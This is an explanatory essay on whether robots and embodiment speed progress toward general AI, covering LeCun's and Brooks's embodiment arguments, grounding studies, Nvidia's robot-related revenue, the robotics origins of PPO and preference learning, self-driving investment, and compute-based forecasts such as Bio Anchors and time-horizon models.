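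The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Bytes measure storage, and one moment of a child's view is usually almost identical to the next. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but says it is dense with information about how the world works. That may be true, but it is much harder to measure than bytes. Children who are blind from birth receive almost none of those 115 terabytes and still become generally intelligent, so a human-level mind doesn't need that much visual data. Blind children do have hands and legs, though, so their case doesn't settle whether a mind needs a body.

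LeCun's argument is also a weak argument for robots. The child in his calculation only has to watch, and developers can collect video with ordinary cameras. A better mechanical hand would not help them do that. Robots would help more with the other half of a world model, the link between an action and its result, because they can record which motor commands led to which outcome.

Other researchers share parts of this view. Pascale Fung of AMI Labs calls world models indispensable for AI in the real world, according to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. According to IT之家, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius, and that an AI should build physical intuition by simulating a body in a virtual world before it derives formulas or writes code. This would require computing power but no physical robot, though Quartz points out that accurate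 simulations are expensive to build.

### What models have done without bodies

Language was Turing's example of something that might need a body, and language models learned it from text. In 2026, models without bodies settled mathematical questions open for decades and completed software work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. LeCun doesn't dispute these achievements. At a press event in Seoul in October, he said that AI could prove theorems and pass professional exams, according to *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026). *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he described current AI as replaying knowledge people had already accumulated, except in mathematics and software.

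Those are large exceptions, because if a mind could develop only through a body, original mathematics would be one of the last fields in which we should expect an AI without one to succeed.

A defender of the claim could reply that language models get their grounding from people with bodies, who wrote the training text and whose experience of weight, distance and pain shaped its language. This may well be correct, but it would mean that an AI can get the benefits of a body from human writing, without a robot of its own. Brooks once compared AI researchers with engineers of the 1890s who ride on a modern airliner and go home to copy what they saw, without understanding why it flies. Language models similarly copy the finished products of human thought, and this has worked far better than his comparison suggests.

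A better reply is that mathematics and software are unusual because a computer can check the answers. That would explain why they are LeCun's two exceptions. Housework may then lag because it lacks data and automatic checks, rather than because models lack bodily experience. Desk jobs with no automatic check, such as managing a team, could help show which explanation is right. If models stay poor at those jobs even after developers find good ways to score the work, the case that general intelligence needs a body gets stronger.

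Some work in natural science, such as deriving equations, resembles mathematics, but running experiments requires physical work. LeCun himself sees great potential for AI to assist in materials science and the study of catalysts. A technician can do the physical work, so the need for it doesn't mean that the AI interpreting the results must have learned through a body.

Brooks distinguished embodiment from situatedness, which means dealing directly with the here and now instead of with an abstract description. He may have been right that intelligence needs situatedness but wrong that it needs a body. Today's software agents, like the softbots of the 1990s, are situated in a computer but have no body.

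Robots still do badly at physical tasks that people do without effort. LeCun noted in Seoul that they struggle with household tasks that a 10-year-old can do without training, and he often says that no machine matches a house cat. These failures are little evidence for any one of the three claims over the others, because all three predict them, as does the simpler explanation that robot hands are poor. OpenAI's finding that general models could control robots directly fits the view that AI can become generally intelligent first and be given a body later.

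### What language models know about touch and movement

A more direct test compares what models and people know about bodily experience. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues had four models rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales had little direct connection with the body, such as how exciting a word is. Others measured how much a person experiences something, such as a flower, by smelling it or by moving their torso. They then checked whether a model agreed with a person as closely as two people agreed with each other.

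GPT-3.5, trained only on text, showed no detectable shortfall compared with people on four of the seven general scales, but it fell short on all six sensory scales and all five movement scales. GPT-4, also trained on images, matched people on all seven general scales, four of the sensory scales and two of the movement scales. The gap was widest for movement, as one would expect if text lacks bodily data. If the models had generally failed to develop a mind, the other scales should have been affected too.

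GPT-4's scores also suggest that a model can learn a lot about bodies second-hand. Its ratings for touch, sight, and actions of the hand and arm matched people's ratings more closely than those matched one another. This may be because a model's ratings resemble an average person's, and an average usually matches individuals better than they match one another. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely connected with vision. Training on images probably helped, but the two models also differed in other ways, and both are now old.

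Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tried to close the gap without a body or new pictures by training a small model, GPT-4o-mini, further on people's ratings. The match between the model's pattern of similarities between words and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. A version trained on Dutch ratings of the senses also improved on English words and on movement, which its training had left out. But training on similar information in a question-and-answer format barely improved the model's ratings. It is therefore doubtful that the model gained a general understanding of bodies, and it may mostly have learned to produce the numbers that people give.

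Newer models still differ from people when asked open questions about what words bring to mind. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, what came to mind for abstract words. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting or a feeling of awe. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. Across hundreds of words, the correlation between the kinds of answer that models and people gave never exceeded 0.38, whereas two groups of people would correlate at above 0.9. But when asked directly to rate how strongly words relate to the senses, emotions and so on, the newer models came within about 0.1 of human agreement.

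The gap in free answers didn't shrink reliably in larger or stronger models. LeCun's supporters could take this as evidence that scale won't fix the problem. But models became much better at mathematics and programming without coming to associate words as people do, so those abilities can't depend heavily on humanlike word associations. All three studies measure resemblance to people, and an AI could perform as well as people on nearly all tasks while associating the word "art" with quite different things.

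The studies are more consistent with the claim that bodies supply missing data than with the claim that minds can't develop without bodies. The 82,000 or so humanoids projected for 2026, working eight hours a day, would record as much visual data every day as 41 children take in during their first four years, by LeCun's figures. But cameras worn by people could record similar video for much less money. Unlike those cameras, robots also record forces and motor commands, together with their effects on the world. Those records would bring cognitive AGI sooner only if they made a model better at something besides moving.

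## The view that industrial investment in robots speeds up general AI

Robots could also bring general AI sooner even if models learned nothing from them. Robot companies buy chips, hire engineers and raise money from investors, as do companies that develop language models. This view doesn't depend on Brooks's theory of intelligence, only on the assumption that a bigger robot industry makes the whole AI industry bigger.

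Industrial investment in robots might speed up general AI in several ways. Robot makers' purchases help pay for better chips, and robots at work collect data. Roboticists invent training methods that other people reuse. Impressive robots may also draw students and investors to AI. It is harder to judge how much any of this adds now that language models attract far more money than robots do.

### Video games and AI chips

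The best precedent for this view comes from video games. Nvidia, now the leading maker of AI chips, spent its early years selling graphics chips to gamers. Drawing a scene means repeating the same few calculations for millions of pixels many times a second, so a graphics chip has hundreds of small processors working at once. Training a neural network also takes a huge number of simple multiplications and additions, many of which a computer can do at the same time. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported that a graphics chip could train some networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor.

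Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, became popular three years later. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a network with 60 million parameters to recognise objects in photographs. The training took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards that had launched at about $500 each. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the correct label was missing from their system's five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Many other researchers then switched to deep learning, and Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI.

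Gamers had paid for those graphics cards to be developed, which shows that an industry can speed up AI without meaning to. Gaming had this effect because it was a much bigger business than AI. Nvidia took in about $4 billion in its financial year ending January 2012, mostly from graphics. The researchers who wanted fast chips for neural networks worked in a few university groups, which could never have paid a company to design one.

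### What robot makers spend on chips

Robots don't have that advantage today. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal put Nvidia's revenue from robots, cars and drones at about $10 billion a year, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). Nvidia's own closest figure is from May, when its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that "physical AI" had brought in more than $9 billion over the previous 12 months (*Q1 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). Both figures are for sales, not profits, and neither separates robots from cars.

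Physical AI made up roughly 3% of Nvidia's revenue of about $303 billion over the four quarters to July 2026. In the following quarter, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. The other $8.2 billion came from the part of the business that makes computers for robots, cars, PCs and games consoles, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

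It isn't clear how much of the physical AI money pays for computers inside machines. In August Kress said that carmakers had spent $8 billion in 12 months on equipment for their own sites (Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026)), but she did not say whether this overlapped with the physical AI figure. If it does, much of the money is being spent on data-centre equipment, which is more useful to developers of language models than a robot's small onboard computer. On the other hand, the physical AI figure may not include chips that robot companies rent through cloud providers.

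If Nvidia lost all its customers in robots, cars and drones, and the $10 billion they bring in, its revenue would be set back by roughly two and a half weeks. Its revenue has been doubling in about a year, and at that rate it takes about that long to grow from $293 billion to $303 billion. The effect on AI progress would probably be smaller still, because Nvidia would have plenty of other buyers for the chips.

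Those other buyers are already waiting. In August Nvidia said its customers' forecasts pointed to sales doubling again the next year, but it expected to have only enough supply for growth of about 70%, with shortages lasting at least until the end of its 2028 financial year. While supply is this tight, a robot maker's order for data-centre chips helps general AI only if it eventually leads suppliers to build factories they would not have built for language models alone.

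Future sales could be larger. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, expected physical AI revenue to grow tenfold within a decade. That would be about $100 billion a year, less than Nvidia sold in the three months to October 2026.

A better argument for robots is that they could keep chip development going if spending on language models collapsed. Ten billion dollars is nearly as much as Nvidia's revenue in the financial year ending January 2020, just before it released the A100, a chip that many developers used to train language models. Robots and cars might therefore support a serious chip company by themselves. This is a reason to expect them to soften a slump, but not to matter much during a boom.

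For now, AI spending does more to fund chips for robots than robotics spending does to fund chips for AI. Nvidia's data-centre business grew nearly thirteenfold after ChatGPT appeared, according to the company's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The $3,499 robot computer that Fortune (2025) describes uses Blackwell, a family of chip designs that Nvidia also sells to data centres. Roboticists now benefit from chips that a richer industry paid for, as the Toronto researchers did.

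### From a simulated backflip to ChatGPT

There is a stronger case that robotics has helped general AI through its methods. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with two techniques that researchers had tested largely on simulated robots and video games and published in 2017.

One of them is proximal policy optimization (PPO), by John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI. If a program in reinforcement learning changes its behaviour too much after a few lucky attempts, it can ruin what it has already learned. PPO limits each change. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and let A be how much better the action turned out than expected. The program adjusts itself to maximise the average of

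min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where "clip" replaces any r below 0.8 with 0.8 and any r above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose the program chose an action 10% of the time and it went well. Raising the probability to 12% improves the score, but raising it further gains nothing, so the program has no reason to go beyond that before it collects new experience. For an action that went badly, the same rule removes the incentive to go below 8%.

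Schulman's group tested PPO on simulated robots that had to run, hop or swim, including a humanoid that had to get up again while cubes hit it. They also tested it on 49 Atari games.

The other technique is learning from human preferences, which Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed for goals that are hard to write down. For example, it's difficult to give a formula for a good backflip, but easy to say which of two attempts looks better. A person watches pairs of short video clips and picks the better one each time. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices. If R1 and R2 are the scores of two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

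1 / (1 + e^−(R1 − R2))

so a lead of two points means a probability of about 88%. The program then practises against the reward model, and the person only has to answer more questions now and then. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour.

A helpful answer, like a good backflip, is hard to define. In 2019 OpenAI researchers replaced the video clips with passages of text and used PPO to train a language model against the reward model. In 2022 OpenAI again combined a reward model with PPO to train InstructGPT, ChatGPT's immediate predecessor. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

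This is good evidence for the student's worry on LessWrong. A method that researchers tested on robots worked in an AI with no body, and it contributed to the most influential AI product of the decade. It would be reasonable to expect the same of a good theory of continual learning.

The 2017 work by Schulman and Christiano is much weaker evidence that investment in robots speeds up AI, because the robots they used existed only in software. Most of them ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that Emanuel Todorov and colleagues at the University of Washington had built for research on control. Better motors or cheaper hands would not have helped Schulman or Christiano finish any sooner. OpenAI trained a physical robot hand with PPO only later, after the method had been developed.

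PPO might not have been essential either. In 2024 Arash Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere, a language-model company, found that variants of a much simpler method from 1992 worked at least as well for training language models on human preferences. The same year, while working on mathematics, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a modified form of PPO that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. Work on language models now produces new training methods itself, so language-model developers depend less on robotics for them than they did in 2017.

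Physical robots played some part in Schulman's career. After a short time in neuroscience, he joined a robotics group at Berkeley, where his early work included teaching a robot to tie knots. He later helped to found OpenAI and led the team that made ChatGPT. Robots may well attract other people who end up in general AI, but they also keep people in robotics. Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, says in a discussion published by AIhub (2026) that the robot football competition RoboCup got her excited about robotics, and she has stayed in the field. The 2026 competition had 55 humanoid teams. Some of their members will probably move to language models, but others would have worked on language models if robot football had not drawn them into robotics.

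### Where the investment comes from

Investors have put more money into robots. Robotics start-ups raised about $27.6 billion worldwide in 1,009 deals in 2025 (PitchBook, *Q4 2025 Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends*). Chinese companies working on embodied AI raised nearly $14 billion in the first half of 2026 (Yicai, *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion*, 2026). The two totals cover different kinds of company, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate, but the Chinese figure is about half of PitchBook's worldwide total for all of 2025.

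General AI raised far more than robotics. Nvidia puts worldwide venture funding for AI at $265 billion in 2025 and more than $400 billion in the first half of 2026. American start-ups of every kind raised $412.7 billion in those six months, according to Axios (2026).

Nvidia also estimates that about 70% of AI venture funding goes on computing. The share is presumably lower for robot start-ups, which also have to pay for motors, sensors and workshops. Even at 70%, the $27.6 billion from 2025 would have bought about $19 billion of computing, equal to about 9% of Nvidia's $216 billion revenue in roughly the same year.

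Some of this money would probably never have gone into AI otherwise. Yicai's list of investors includes the carmakers SAIC and BAIC, which can use robots in their factories and have much less reason to invest in chatbots. But it also includes Alibaba and Tencent, which develop their own language models and could have spent the money on those.

Yicai attributed the Chinese surge partly to progress in language models. Huang described the industry's history in the same order in 2025, as four waves of AI: speech and image recognition, generative AI, agents, and then physical AI. So robot funding is partly a result of progress in general AI.

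### Data from robots at work

Robots at work can also record data for the next model, as François Candelon and Pierre Asséo note in *The jagged frontier gets a body* (2026). (Asséo invests in physical AI and helps to sell the Chinese company AgiBot's robots in Europe.)

The large number of robots in factories has not solved the shortage of robot data. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, and has about 2 million in use, according to Parekh. But their work is too repetitive to supply much new data, and their owners may not want to share recordings of the factory.

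The most spectacular recent progress in robotics came mostly from sources other than large fleets of robots. At Beijing's robot games in August 2026, a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, though it couldn't stop and crashed into a padded barrier. The winning time a year earlier was 21.5 seconds. Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, credits the improvement in humanoids to better hardware and algorithms, along with walking controllers trained in simulation. This training doesn't require a large fleet because engineers transfer the controllers to real machines only afterwards.

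The resulting controllers are also tiny. The robot maker Figure says its balance system has 10 million parameters, many thousands of times fewer than a large language model. It is hard to see what a language model could learn from such a small controller.

Hands are a more promising source of data, because simulators model contact badly, so companies need recordings of real objects being handled. In the Beijing events that tested dexterity, such as picking up beans with tweezers, people controlled many of the robots remotely. Recordings of such work could be very useful for training the next robot. They would help general AI only if the skill transferred to other kinds of task and the companies that train general models could get the recordings.

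### What self-driving cars contributed

Self-driving cars are a good test of this view because they are robots, and large investment in them began about a decade before the humanoid boom. In October 2022 Bloomberg, drawing on an estimate from the consultancy McKinsey, put total investment at about $100 billion. General Motors alone spent more than $10 billion on its subsidiary Cruise before it stopped funding robotaxis in 2024. Outside estimates put the computing cost of GPT-3's main training run at only a few million dollars. If even one dollar in ten thousand had gone from cars to language models, it would have paid for a run of that size.

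The clearest contribution of investment in self-driving cars was to help build a data-labeling industry that chatbot developers later used. Self-driving car companies needed workers to draw boxes around the cars and pedestrians in millions of pictures, and Scale AI, founded in 2016, grew by supplying them. When OpenAI first trained a language model on human preferences in 2019, it hired Scale to collect those preferences, and it later found some of the workers for InstructGPT through Scale. OpenAI also recruited workers through Upwork, a general freelancing website, and could probably have found all of them there with some extra effort.

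People moved in both directions. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, left in 2017 to run Tesla's AI team for self-driving and returned to OpenAI in 2023. He presumably learned a lot at Tesla about training large networks, but OpenAI developed GPT-3 and ChatGPT while he was away.

The car industry paid for few of Nvidia's chips. In the company's financial year ending January 2023, which included the release of ChatGPT, its automotive business brought in about $900 million out of $27 billion. That is roughly 3%, the same share as robots, cars and drones have now. In 2024, however, CNBC reported that Elon Musk had redirected a large order of 12,000 Nvidia processors from Tesla to his companies X and xAI, a language-model developer, with Tesla to receive a later delivery in exchange. This gave xAI computing power some months earlier and delayed Tesla's, but did not increase the world's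 supply of chips.

Driving footage has had no obvious effect on general-purpose models, although Tesla had hundreds of thousands of cars on the road by 2019. Driving companies have instead borrowed from language AI. Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for translation in 2017, and driving companies later adopted it. In 2024 Waymo, Google's sister company, described EMMA, an experimental driving system it had built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model.

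In 2019 Brooks argued in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that the slow progress of self-driving cars was bad news for anyone expecting AGI soon. He reasoned that a human-level AI would have to be able to drive, so it couldn't arrive before self-driving cars did. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, thought it would take 30 to 50 years to phase the cars in. Brooks's argument holds if AGI includes driving, but slow progress in driving didn't show how quickly AI would improve at everything else. Argo AI, a self-driving company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, shut down in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

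## The view that computing hardware sets the pace

People who think computing power sets the pace believe AI improves mainly because developers can afford more computation every year, so they aren't surprised that self-driving companies borrowed methods from language AI. If they are right, better chips would bring AGI sooner, and robots would matter only if they changed how much computation developers could get.

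### Moravec's long wait

Hans Moravec came to this view in the early 1970s, when his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to interpret stereo pictures in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only theory was missing. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that McCarthy joked the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

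Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI programs improve as fast as researchers get better computers. His evidence came mostly from robot vision. A computer that performed a million instructions per second could follow a white line. With 100 million it could follow a road, and with 1,000 million it could build a rough three-dimensional picture of its surroundings. Faster machines also changed which methods worked. At about 10 million instructions per second, programs that read printed text relied on hand-made descriptions of letter shapes. Above 100 million, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

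His estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain grew from 1 trillion operations per second in the 1970s to 100 trillion in the late 1990s. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach his target in about ten years, but by 1998 he expected a computer costing about $1,000 to reach the new target in the 2020s.

The hardware part of that forecast has held up well. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, estimates that at the end of 2025 the average $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 175 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or about 44 trillion on 32-bit numbers, which are closer to the ten-digit sums Moravec had in mind. These are peak speeds, and the price covers only the chip, but he was still close for a forecast made 27 years earlier.

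Moravec was much less accurate about what people would pay to train an AI. He expected factories to train robot software on computers up to 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own, then copy the result into every robot. But he saw no reason to use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. The largest AI data centre now has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that sold for about $26,000 in 2025. Developers can justify the expense because they can sell copies of one trained model to millions of customers.

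### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers tend to work as if the available computing power were fixed. If it were, the best way to improve a program would be to build in what people know about the problem, and this does help for a while. But computing soon becomes much cheaper, and simpler methods that can use any amount of it overtake the carefully designed program.

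Sutton named two methods that improve with more computing power, search and learning. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching huge numbers of positions, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Computer Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract.

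A week later, Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people were still building knowledge into AI systems, but in different places. Networks that label photographs work well because someone designed them to recognise an object anywhere in the picture. People also choose the training data and write the labels. Brooks wanted researchers to count everything a system uses, including electricity and human ingenuity, and warned that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs. He also cited computer architects who reported that the time a chip took to double in power was lengthening from one year to twenty.

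The warning about chips was badly wrong for AI. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 for about 5.5 times the price, which means performance doubled about every 14 months. But Brooks was right about the cost. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

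Brooks was also right that people still have to design networks, but this is compatible with most of Sutton's argument. Sutton's rule is about which designs succeed in the long run. For example, people invented the transformer, and it succeeded because it makes good use of more computing.

### A forecast about 20 years too late

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra turned the comparison with brains into a detailed forecast known as Bio Anchors. She asked how much computation it would take to train something like a mind, whereas Moravec had asked how powerful a computer must be to run one. Nobody knew, so she took a weighted average of several guesses. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied with how far ahead the AI had to plan, from seconds to years. Another was based on all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution.

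She then projected effective compute, which is the amount of computation developers can afford multiplied by how efficiently their methods use it. AGI would arrive when effective compute reached the amount needed. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, calls this about 20 years too late, judging by today's estimates.

Cotra's inputs are easier to check than her predicted date, which nobody can score until AGI arrives. Alexander finds that she was close on the growth of spending and the fall in the price of computing but wrong on algorithmic progress. She expected it to raise efficiency by about 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year instead of 3.6.

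Such an error has a large effect over many years. If AGI needed a trillion times the effective compute available in 2020, reaching that level would take nearly 22 years at growth of 3.6 times a year, but less than 12 at 10.7 times a year. Cotra based her figure mainly on one study of an image-recognition task, and warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the forecast.

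Cotra's forecast was roughly right about hardware but decades off because of software, which is a problem for the view that hardware sets the pace. The best reply is that much of the progress in software depended on hardware.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that methods for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from small models to see how much each had contributed. At that scale, all the known improvements together accounted for less than a 100-fold gain. They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. So a developer with more chips gains more from using the transformer.

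They estimate that two changes produced 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch to transformers and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training text. Both changes help more as training runs grow. But their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models are extrapolations. Someone also had to invent the transformer, even if it took many chips to realize its benefits.

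### What pays for the growth in computing

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). Chip price-performance has improved by a factor of about 1.49 a year since 2023, with a plausible range of 1.36 to 1.66.

These rates are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because rates that multiply can then be added. Training compute grows fivefold a year, which is 0.70 orders of magnitude, since 10 to the power 0.70 is about 5. Computing power per dollar grows 1.49 times a year, or 0.17 orders of magnitude, so it supplies about a quarter of the growth in training compute. The other 0.53 has to come from spending, which must grow about 3.4 times a year. This is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that the cost of training rises 3.5 times a year.

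Faster chips account for a similar share of growth since 2018. Epoch AI found that each year developers used 1.69 times as many chips, ran them for 1.53 times as long, and used chips that were 1.41 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips contributed about 27% of the growth, longer runs about a third, and larger numbers of chips the rest.

Chip prices depend on profit margins as well as engineering. Nvidia earns a large profit on each chip, whereas Google pays roughly the production cost for the chips it designs for itself. Epoch AI estimates that one of Google's chips gives Google more than two and a half times as much computing per dollar as the average AI chip gives its buyer. Competition that cut Nvidia's profits could make computing cheaper without any improvement in the chips. Computing per dollar has also risen unevenly, barely changing from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly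 doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The computing power used in the largest training runs may not keep growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. On current trends, the longest runs will reach that limit around 2027. Developers would then need to add chips faster to keep up the same pace. The total computing power of all AI chips sold is growing only 2.5 times a year, so the largest runs can't keep growing fivefold unless they take a rising share of the world's chips. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks the chip supply couldn't grow much faster without dramatic economic changes.

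### How much better do models get?

More computing brings AGI closer only if it makes models better. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much it does, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, while allowing for each model's developer and release date. They estimated that ten times as much training compute would raise a typical score of 50% to about 69%.

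One analysis attributes 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to computing. The top model at the end of the period studied had used nearly 5,000 times as much computing as the top model at the start. Over the same period, methods that spread across the industry made computing only 7.5 times as effective.

Among all 809 models, however, training compute explained only 32% of the differences in scores. Two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. The study also calculates training compute from a model's size and the amount of text used to train it, which leaves out much of the reinforcement learning behind newer models. The study is good evidence that developers built the leading models by using more chips, at least until early 2025, but it doesn't show how quickly AI would have improved if the number of chips had stopped growing.

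### A model of time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use two equations to describe how computing affects both the models and the methods. They measure progress by time horizon, using data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models software tasks of known difficulty and fits a curve showing how success falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that these tasks are tidier than most real jobs, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day's work in an office.

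In the first equation, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C and on a number A that measures the quality of the methods:

Y = F(A × C)

F is an unknown function. If A doubles, developers can get the same result from half the computation. The second equation describes how fast the methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast A rises, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the computing power researchers use for experiments. The positive number λ determines how much extra experiments help, and β determines how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

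Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E stayed fixed, A would keep rising, but its growth rate would fall as the easy ideas ran out. Steady progress therefore needs more and more experiments. In the long run, the growth rate of A equals λ/β times the growth rate of E. An estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95, so ten times as much computing for experiments would eventually make the methods almost nine times better.

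Whitfill and colleagues then assume that computing for training and for experiments grows at the same rate. If a company's total computing grows more slowly, the training runs grow more slowly and so do the improvements in methods. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and computing both grew at roughly constant rates. Within the model, this can only happen if F is a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same amount. It follows that

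growth of time horizon = c × growth of computing

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of computing would halve the growth rate of time horizons.

The past trends alone can't show that computing caused the longer horizons, because the growth rates of any two steadily growing quantities have a constant ratio, even if neither affects the other. So the group also compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The developers of each family trained its small and large versions in much the same way, so differences in method should hardly matter.

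If the power law is right, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. The lines levelled off a little at the top, perhaps because Meta had trained its larger Llama models on the same amount of text as the small ones. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%. With methods held fixed, ten times the training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

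This supports the first equation fairly well, though the group estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. It does not test the second equation, because the methods did not change within a family. The claim that more chips produce better methods depends on separate evidence, such as the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's projections, in which the company's computing grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and then slows. Under those projections, AI would reach a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays would be even longer.

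### What faster chips would do

The same model can estimate how much time better chips would save. Suppose price-performance improved twice as fast, by 0.34 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.17, while spending grew as before. Each year, a dollar would then buy about 2.2 times as much computing as the year before. Training compute would grow by 0.87 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.70, or more than sevenfold instead of fivefold.

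Time horizons would also grow faster, in the ratio 0.87 to 0.70. A milestone 70 months away would arrive in about 56 months (70 × 0.70 / 0.87), 14 months sooner. The table compares this with other changes that begin today and last until the milestone.

| Change | Growth in training compute (orders of magnitude a year) | Months to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 70 |
| Price-performance improves twice as fast | 0.87 | 56 |
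| Price-performance stops improving | 0.53 | 92 |
| Spending grows half as fast | 0.435 | 113 |

Spending matters more than chip design here because it accounts for three times as much of the growth. A single breakthrough also saves less time than a lasting increase in the rate of improvement. If chips suddenly gave twice as much computing per dollar and then improved at the old rate, the milestone would arrive about five months sooner. If faster improvement began only after three years, because new chips take time to design and manufacture, it would save less than seven months.

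The assumption that spending grows as before may be wrong in either direction. Developers might buy even more chips if each one were better value, or chipmakers might raise prices while supplies were short and keep most of the benefit.

Neither equation includes robots, so in this model they can bring the milestone closer only by giving AI developers more computing power. Nvidia's sales for robots, cars and drones make up roughly 3% of its revenue. If those sales somehow gave developers 3% more training compute, the milestone would arrive about a week sooner.

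### Researchers and the 2026 trend

The model's biggest assumption is that researchers are never the bottleneck. Its second equation has a term for experimental computing but none for the researchers who design the experiments. This assumption also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress takes off without more chips. In June 2026, METR (2026) judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. The assumption may become less reasonable as AI systems get closer to doing so.

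Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version of their model that includes researchers. In that version, halving the growth of computing while OpenAI's staff kept growing by a factor of 1.6 a year slowed the growth of time horizons by about 45%, instead of 50%. The same adjustment reduces the benefit of faster chip progress from 14 months to about 12.5 months. Even this version assumes that extra chips can make up for a shortage of researchers, which would be too optimistic if good ideas were much scarcer than chips.

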